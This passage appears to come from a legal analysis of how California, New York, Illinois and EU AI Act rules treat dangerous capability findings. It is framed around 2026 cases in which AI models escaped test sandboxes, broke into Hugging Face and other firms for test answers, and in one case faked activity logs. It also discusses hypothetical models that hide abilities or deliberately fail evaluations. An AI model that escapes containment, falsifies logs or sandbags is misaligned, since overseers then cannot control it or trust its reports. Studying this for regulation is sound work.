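Illinois followed in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident by the same four alternatives as California and New York, so an incident there must also involve harm unless the model deceives its developer. All three states' definitions therefore leave out most of what a developer might learn about a model before anyone is hurt. The American Enterprise Institute, comparing the three states, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly.

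The statute's reporting duty is narrower than Capitol News Illinois (2026) suggested when it wrote that developers will have to report "any incidents that could cause harm", which might well include Case A. The statute requires faster disclosure, within 24 hours, when an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and New York's amended Act has the same clause. But the clause applies only to incidents that already count as critical safety incidents, so a developer that discovers an equally urgent danger by testing its model has no duty under it.

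## How authorities treated the 2026 break-ins by AI models

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests. These intrusions are a good test of the incident laws because they went further than the discovery of a dangerous capability. If a law does not require a real break-in to be reported, it is unlikely to require a report of a capability discovered in a laboratory, although that depends on why the law does not cover the break-in.

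### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI's case is the best documented. The company was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

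The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a report with more details in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI gave the researchers access to only 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

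Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing, and had added a fourth incident by September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model a month later in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

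None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm from the Hugging Face breach as limited. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

### California's view that SB 53 did not apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents.

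It is not publicly known whether any company filed a report with the Office anyway. Snow testified about what the law required, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so the lack of a published report is weak evidence that none was filed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

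Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but his work on it was not finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the incident because it had several "pathways" to a report. He is probably right, since one pathway was a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, which fits the break-in well. The state would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that.

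### The OpenAI case under the four alternatives

The theft clause does not apply. The public accounts describe an intrusion into another company's systems, not access to a frontier model's weights, and they mention no injuries.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to rule out, because Hugging Face did suffer some harm, though far below the statutory scale. Even if smaller harm is enough, an attack on a model-hosting platform by agents looking for test answers probably did not carry a material risk of catastrophe.

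OpenAI's models escaped its control, at least for a time, but the loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury, and no one was killed or hurt. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered damage to "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face's costs might well have qualified.

The deception clause applies even when no harm occurs, which weakens the official answer. KQED overlooked the clause when it reported that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

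Arnold and Llerena considered the deception clause and found each element uncertain. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The report by METR and Redwood has since provided some evidence on this question. Faking an activity log is a natural example of a deceptive technique, and if the agents did so to mislead OpenAI, the deception was aimed at the company's monitoring. Snow testified about two weeks before the METR and Redwood report came out, and it is unclear whether the Office has reconsidered its view.

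The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less harmful than mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They add that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone should not be enough to meet the condition.

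One could reasonably reply that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and that the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. Hundreds of agents got past the isolated environment that OpenAI had relied on to hold them. That could justify a much higher estimate of the harm such models might do with a more destructive goal. OpenAI could answer that the test used models without their normal filters and is therefore weak evidence of the danger from its products.

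Based on the evidence now public, the first three alternatives probably do not cover the OpenAI case, but the deception clause might. If Anthropic's finding of no concealment is correct, the deception clause does not apply to the four incidents the company assessed.

California has other ways to investigate, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry into the OpenAI hack. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

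### The AI Office's first information requests

According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a European Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission directly before the incidents became public. It is unclear from the official's statement whether the companies filed formal serious incident reports or contacted the Commission voluntarily.

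The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which also covered copyright.

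Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests in October. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In an interview that month, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and argued that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market.

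Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

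Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) relays in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

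### Three objections under the AI Act

Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act at all, citing the models' market status and the fact that the break-ins happened during tests. A company could also object that no listed harm occurred.

The public evidence does not clearly show that the Hugging Face breach led to any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). But the AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in at another company is much more likely to qualify for a report under its approach than in California.

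This objection would also not affect the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to prove a serious incident had occurred.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) concludes from these definitions that the duties for general-purpose models presuppose a release.

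This objection has considerable support in the Act's text when applied to OpenAI's unreleased model. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. But the duty to assess those risks could still apply only to models that a provider eventually releases. The objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release, so GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently been released already, and if it was available in the EU, OpenAI had duties under the Act.

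**Conduct during testing.** Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model's escape from a test as putting the model into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and a reply from an unnamed Commission official. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

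The comparison explains why a regulator would want jurisdiction but provides no legal basis for it. Companies place products on the market by supplying them, and a model is not supplied to anyone when it breaks into a server. Scannell's objection is therefore strong for a model that has never been released. It is much weaker for tests of a released model, because the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

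### From a break-in to a capability finding

The harm objection also applies to capability findings. If an intrusion did too little damage to be reportable under a clause, a finding that has done no damage is not reportable under it either. In California this reasoning applies to every clause except the one on deception, so Case C, in which a model hid a dangerous ability from its developer, can be reportable even if some break-ins are not.

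The European Commission's interest in the Hugging Face breach does not suggest that it would treat the result of a contained test, as in Case B, as a serious incident.

The other two objections do not apply to capability findings, which by definition concern released models. Someone who argues that the AI Act did not apply to OpenAI's unreleased model can accept that it applies fully to the models in Cases A, B and C. The developer in Case B could not rely on the exemption for testing before release, even though its staff discovered the capability in a test.

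A break-in can also provide evidence about a model already on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available when it took part in the attack, OpenAI had new information about what that model could do without its filters. The Commission's question about changes to the companies' risk assessments directly covers such information, and the Commission could ask the same question about a newly discovered capability.

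But the Commission knew what to ask about because Hugging Face had detected the breach and announced it before OpenAI publicly connected it with its own test. Case B would have no victim to raise the alarm. According to Euronews, independent experts advising the Commission have warned that many incidents may go unreported even among more visible ones like the Hugging Face breach.

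## Frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries in the state laws

Most capability findings are not critical safety incidents in California or New York, but both states also require developers to disclose information about risk. Under section 22757.12 of SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report on each new model. It must also send summaries to the state of the risks from its internal use of models. Sections 1421 and 1422 of New York's RAISE Act contain nearly identical duties. These duties apply whether or not harm has occurred, so a finding could in principle reach the public or the state through any of them.

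### The framework and its yearly review

The frontier AI framework mainly describes procedures. The California Legislature lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors and its response to critical safety incidents. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it.

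The list of ten subjects does not mention discoveries after release. One item covers reviewing risk assessments, but only as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another covers "revisiting and updating" the framework, not the assessments of individual models. A developer may promise to reassess a released model when new evidence appears, but it can apparently cover all ten subjects without making that promise.

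The New York State Senate's text is slightly stronger than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treats the two requirements as the same, but the extra words could help New York's office object to a vague framework. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer and co-written by Ziosi, lists the level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

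Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, regardless of when it made the discovery that prompted it. Discovering a dangerous capability therefore leads to publication only if the developer makes such a change, for example by adding a threshold for a type of weapon it had not considered.

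Even then, the public might learn little, because a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers could learn that a new threshold exists but not which model had crossed it.

### An unchanged model needs no new transparency report

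Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The duty to publish a report arises only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

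In Cases A, B and C, people have learned more about a model that is neither new nor modified, so no new transparency report is due. This is the main gap in the state disclosure rules. In the EU, by contrast, a signatory of the Code of Practice would have to update its Model Report if the finding materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

The definition of "deploying" does not close this gap, because the model being deployed must also be new or modified. Both states define the word as making a model available to a third party, which a developer arguably does whenever another customer signs up. But a model that has been on sale for eight months is neither new nor modified.

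Neither state defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, so the companies largely set this trigger themselves. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model qualifies only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the risks. Google looks for such increases after further training. A dangerous ability that an unchanged model already had would not meet this test.

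It is harder to say how the laws apply when a developer makes an old model more capable without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to laboratory equipment or letting it use more computation for each answer. Both laws refer to a modified version of a *frontier model*, which they define by its training, so the developer could reasonably argue that it had changed only the product around the model.

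Whether a developer must produce a report can depend more on how it responds to a finding than on the finding itself. If the developer in Case A retrains its model to refuse requests about biological weapons, it has a modified version and must consider whether the modification is substantial. If it puts a new filter in front of the same model, it probably does not have to produce a report. Under Google's test, even retraining would probably not require one, because a model that refuses more requests has not gained a capability.

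A developer can publish an update voluntarily. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but New York left that language out of its law.

### How a summary of internal use may include a released model

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. This duty is especially useful for unreleased models, but it also covers released models that a company's employees use, as they often do. If such a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, and the company considers that ability when it assesses internal use, the summary should include it.

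The state would then learn about a released model only incidentally, because the duty depends on what the model might do inside the company, not on what customers might do with it. Case C, in which a model hid an ability from its developer, is the most likely to appear in a summary. Both states require frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and a model that deceives its developer during testing may well do that. Case B could appear too, since a model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided might launch one from the company's own network.

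Case A is a poor fit for an assessment of internal use because the main danger comes from customers who want a biological weapon. Such an assessment might consider an employee with the same aim, but Google concludes in its framework that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of insider misuse. OpenAI applies its framework to internal use only in some cases, and only to the risk that models circumvent oversight.

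Summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office must agree to it. Both laws also mention "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear whether these updates concern the risks or the schedule. If they concern the risks, a developer should report a serious finding before the next summary is due. The words "any assessment" leave another gap, because a developer that has not reassessed a model has nothing new to summarise.

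The public will not see these summaries. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries. California restricts access to officials with a specific need to know. Its law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's office may share its summaries with other government bodies, which gives a finding a better chance of reaching someone with the expertise to judge it.

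New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever its information changes materially. The New York State Senate lists mostly corporate details for the statement, such as owners, addresses and contacts, but it must also contain "all the information required by the office". If the office asked for a list of models that had crossed a developer's capability thresholds, finding that another model had crossed one could require a new filing. A developer could object that the statement is meant for registration.

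### Which promises the states can enforce

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. If a company promised in its framework to notify the state within ten days of confirming that a released model had crossed a threshold, it would take on a duty that the laws themselves don't impose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published policies on what they do after release, but none of the three policies discussed here contains such a promise.

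On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which expressly serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and summarises how the company follows the EU Code of Practice. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it "will update our Model Report as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

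This promise restates a voluntary European commitment, but in a document that California law obliges OpenAI to follow. If OpenAI confirmed a finding like the one in Case A and left its Model Report unchanged, California's attorney general could argue that it had violated SB 53, even though SB 53 doesn't require the update. OpenAI would point to the words "as appropriate" in response. OpenAI has also not promised to publish the updated report or send it to California, so the state might never notice that an update was missing.

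OpenAI's other statements about released models are weaker. The company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed. Every six months it will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI does recognise that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

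Google comes closest to promising to tell a government about a capability. It writes that "we aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it assesses that a model has reached one of its critical capability levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information can include evaluation results and plans for safeguards, and the passage applies whether or not the model is new. However, Google states only an aim, not a firm commitment, and sets no deadline. It could also add a filter before contacting anyone and then decide that the risk was no longer unmitigated. It is uncertain whether a state could enforce this passage, because nothing in the document identifies it as the framework that SB 53 requires.

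Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for the most regular public reporting. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and includes evaluations of their capabilities. A finding about an older model should therefore appear in the next report. Anthropic also promises an earlier analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but not when it discovers something new about an unchanged public model.

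However, this policy is voluntary. In a post about SB 53, Anthropic names a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that meets the law's requirements. A prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the statutory definition of a frontier AI framework, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That reading is probably too broad, because the penalty clause most naturally refers to the framework a developer publishes to comply with the law.

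OpenAI similarly keeps practices that go beyond legal requirements in its older Preparedness Framework, while its new framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". Separating the documents this way lets a company make ambitious public promises that the states cannot easily enforce.

A legally binding framework is still hard to enforce if its wording is unclear. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and described the relevant language in its Preparedness Framework as ambiguous. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation, Fortune reported.

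The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that company frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. SB 53 does little to correct this. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

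Developers can also change their promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but replaced that commitment in February 2026. The company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice more in April and again in May, when it changed its approach to analyses published between Risk Reports, according to Anthropic (2026).

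Anthropic argues that SB 53 ensures the commitments in a developer's framework "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, but a developer can still abandon them if it publishes the change and a justification. A later change should not excuse an earlier violation. It is less clear whether a developer could weaken a commitment just after finding a dangerous capability and rely on the new version before publishing it. It probably could not, because the law requires developers to publish the framework that they comply with.

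### Old safety claims and the ban on false statements

Both states prohibit frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It can apply to statements made anywhere, including in blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies that the states cannot otherwise enforce.

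Suppose the developer in Case A wrote in its transparency report that the model "cannot give meaningful help with biological weapons", and that the claim was honest and reasonable at the time. The developer then confirms the researchers' result but leaves the report on its website. It is unclear whether leaving the report up counts as making a false statement.

The text suggests that it has not. A statement is usually made at a particular moment, and the exception applies if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable", which suggests judging it as of the day of publication. Legislators also required developers to publish changes to their frameworks but created no such duty for transparency reports. Under New York's law, a developer can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if it "fails to correct false information" in its disclosure statement, and the drafters could have used similar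 words for safety claims.

Federal securities law offers a rough comparison. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate a rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. State courts would not have to follow that decision when interpreting the state AI laws.

The opposing argument is that a developer makes the statements on its web page to everyone who opens it, including people who open it after the finding. The developer controls the page and knows it is wrong. A California court could also rely on the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally, and would probably be most willing to do so if the developer were still directing customers to the page.

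The developer's position is much weaker if it repeats the claim to a customer, or links to the old report in an announcement, after learning of the finding, because it would then struggle to show good faith. Careful lawyers will also prefer a past-tense claim such as "our tests in March found no meaningful help" to "the model cannot help", because the finding makes only the second one false.

Even on the broad reading, the ban does not require a developer to notify anyone. The developer could comply by deleting the claim without explanation.

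### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Legislators reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York has the same maximum for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, the penalties apply to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its framework.

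A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Penalties for several violations could total more, but neither law specifies how to count violations when a developer ignores a promise for months.

As with incident reports, smaller frontier developers face no penalty under these clauses if they omit a transparency report or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general might try to enforce these developers' duties through the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but SB 53 does not mention that option. The RAISE Act does not give private individuals a right to sue over violations.

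### Case A through each channel

The table assumes that the developer in Case A confirms the outside researchers' finding about biological weapons.

| Channel | Does the finding trigger it? | Who sees the result | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly framework review | No, the review is due anyway and may change nothing | The public, if the developer makes a material change | Up to a year for the review |
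| Material change to the framework | Only if the developer changes its procedures | The public, with possible redactions | Within 30 days of the change |
| Transparency report | No, unless the developer substantially modifies the model | The public, with possible redactions | By the release of the modified version |
| Summary of internal use | Probably not, because the danger comes mainly from customers | The state office, in confidence | Within three months, or on another schedule |
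| Promise in the framework | Depends on the wording; OpenAI's could require an updated Model Report | The AI Office, for a Model Report | No deadline in the state laws |
| Ban on false statements | No duty to notify, but the developer must not repeat a claim it knows is false | Anyone who notices a correction | From the developer's next statement |

The exclusion for public information matters more here than for incident reports, because the internal-use summaries and the main ban on false statements both refer to catastrophic risk. If a developer decides the exclusion applies, it can argue that its earlier claim of no catastrophic risk is still true.

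A framework can set a stricter standard than the statute. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold by providing information published since then, even if the statutory exclusion applied.

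## When a disputed finding starts a reporting deadline

Incident laws give developers a fixed number of hours or days to report, but that period starts only once the developer knows enough about the incident. The laws define that knowledge differently, and the differences matter most when the evidence is new and experts disagree about it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
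| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours |
| Both state laws, for urgent danger | Discovering that a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other listed harms |

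### What counts as "discovering" in California

The California Legislature did not define "discovering". Discovery might happen when an engineer first sees the evidence of an incident, or only when the company's managers accept that evidence as proof. On the state's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES doesn't explain which moment counts.

Under SB 53, discovering an incident probably requires convincing evidence, but not a finished investigation. The law's whistleblower chapter protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their company's activities pose a serious danger. Legislators did not use a similar test for incidents, which suggests that discovery takes more than a reasonable belief. But the state's form must ask only for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.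 A developer can supply all of that before it understands everything that happened, and may amend its report when it learns more.

A California Assembly analysis inaccurately describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The enacted text counts from discovery, which can come long after the incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. A deadline that ran from the incident could expire before anyone knew about it. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a company more time to report if it doesn't look very hard for incidents.

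### Reasonable belief in New York

Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it has reason to believe that one has. The deadline should run from whichever comes first. A developer might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination, but that would make the second trigger almost useless, because a company rarely determines that something has happened before it has reason to believe it. The governor's press release, which the New York Law Journal quoted, mentioned only the 72 hours after "determining" that an incident occurred, but the statute prevails over a press release.

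The second trigger depends partly on what the developer actually knows. The Act does not penalise a developer for failing to find facts it should have found. Once it has the relevant facts, however, the trigger is met if they support a reasonable belief, whether or not its managers hold that belief. If the safety team reads decisive evidence on Monday, the deadline runs from Monday, even if the company doesn't meet to discuss it until Friday.

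### Awareness and suspicion in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The specific deadlines come from Measure 9.3 of the AI Office's Code of Practice, so they bind only companies that have signed it. These deadlines are in "days", while several others in the Code are in "business days", so weekends presumably count. Signatories may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances".

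A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to a listed harm, but the deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the model's *involvement*. Suppose police tell a company that attackers used its model to write some of the code in an attack that destroyed a power substation. The company now knows that its model was involved, though it may not know whether that code caused the damage. If it is reasonably likely that the code did, the company has two days from when the police told it to report.

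For comparison, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident immediately after they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) interprets the deadlines as starting when the provider is aware of both a possible incident and such a link. But the European Commission's draft guidance starts the 15-day maximum when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, which leaves less time to study the cause before reporting. The Commission also expects providers to file an incomplete first report when the facts are unclear. For example, a provider that cannot yet tell whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should still file within two days.

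The Code takes the same approach to missing facts. Signatories record what they don't yet know, update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### The 24-hour rule

In both states, a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident carries "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

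As in Illinois, this rule applies only if a critical safety incident has already occurred and that incident poses the risk, so it does not make a dangerous capability reportable. If a developer's tests show on a Friday that any customer could get expert help with a nerve agent, the rule does not require the developer to notify anyone by Saturday. Even if the rule did not require an existing incident, it might be hard to call the risk imminent if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

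In a critical safety incident, someone has usually already been harmed, so the 24-hour rule concerns further harm. For example, an attacker may have killed one person with a pathogen and still have more of it. The rule can apply before anyone is hurt only under the deception alternative, for instance if a model has deceived its developer and is interfering with a hospital's equipment.

New York's version may require firmer knowledge for the more urgent report. Its ordinary 72-hour deadline can start with a reasonable belief, but its 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer "discovers" the imminent risk.

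The wording is also unclear about where the report goes. The developer must choose an authority suited to the kind of incident and must disclose "as required by law". The developer could argue that this phrase limits the duty to disclosures that another law already requires, but the clause would then add almost nothing. The statutes also don't expressly require a second report to the state office after an urgent call to the police. They probably still require one, because the police need to stop the danger and the office needs to keep track of incidents.

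### How experts come to disagree about a capability

Suppose an outside team gets a released model to do something dangerous in 5 of 100 attempts, and the developer then tries 20 times and fails every time. If the true success rate is 5%, the developer had about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of failing all 20 times, so its result is weak evidence against the finding. A hundred straight failures would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 0.6%. The results may also differ because the two teams tested different versions of the model or different filters.

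Replication matters less for some legal questions than for scientific ones. The deception alternative can apply even if a model doesn't use deceptive techniques reliably, so one genuine episode can be enough. If outsiders send records of such an episode, the developer's most urgent task is to check whether they are authentic, perhaps by finding the same session in its own logs.

Experts may instead agree about what the model wrote but disagree about how much it adds to public information. Case A is not an incident either way. The dispute can matter in Case C, because the deception is an incident only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk excludes publicly available information. If the model was hiding knowledge of pathogens, the developer might want weeks to search the literature before deciding whether it has an incident.

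Neither state law specifies whether the reporting deadline keeps running during such a search, or who must show that the exclusion applies. If developers could wait for a complete literature review, New York's 72-hour deadline would have little effect. It would be more reasonable to expect a report unless the developer already has a public source. The dispute does not arise if the hidden ability is carrying out cyberattacks, because the exclusion covers only information.

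The third common dispute is about elicitation. An outside team may have needed special tools, thousands of attempts or fine-tuning to get its result, and the developer may object that no ordinary user would do the same. That objection is relevant to how likely harm is, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. The AI Office defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", so effort alone doesn't make a result unreliable.

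However, elicitation can prove an ability without proving deception. Suppose a model scored 10% in the developer's tests before release, and outsiders later raise its score to 80%. The model may have failed the first tests deliberately, or the tests may have been poor. The finding could be a critical safety incident only if the model failed deliberately. The developer would need further evidence of that, such as written reasoning in which the model plans to fail.

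The Code sets high standards for signatories' own evaluations, including reproducibility and evidence that the results reflect behaviour outside the laboratory, but it does not make those standards a condition for reporting an incident. A company that waited for an outsider's evidence to meet them could easily miss a deadline that depends on reasonable suspicion.

### Whose knowledge counts

All three texts refer to what the developer or signatory knows, but none explains whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties. Under that approach, the deadline would probably start running when a safety researcher reads an outsider's evidence, but might not when a salesperson hears a rumour about it. An unread email is harder to classify, because the company has received the facts but it is doubtful that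 it has "learned" them.

Developers cannot easily claim that outsiders had no way to reach them, because both states require a transparency report to include a way for people to contact the developer. Signatories of the Code have also promised to look for outside information about serious incidents, so a signatory that ignored the messages it received would break this commitment even if the reporting deadline had not started to run.

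Information may also come from competitors. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern". A warning shared this way could reach a company's specialists long before its lawyers.

In November 2025, the institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents from the main American developers. OpenAI told the institute it had "escalation thresholds" and designated response leads. Such procedures are useful, but they shouldn't determine when a company is considered to know something, because the company could then delay that date by adding another level of approval. A large developer could at least promise in its SB 53 framework, which must cover incident response, to pass evidence on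 within a day.

### Whether an outsider's report is enough

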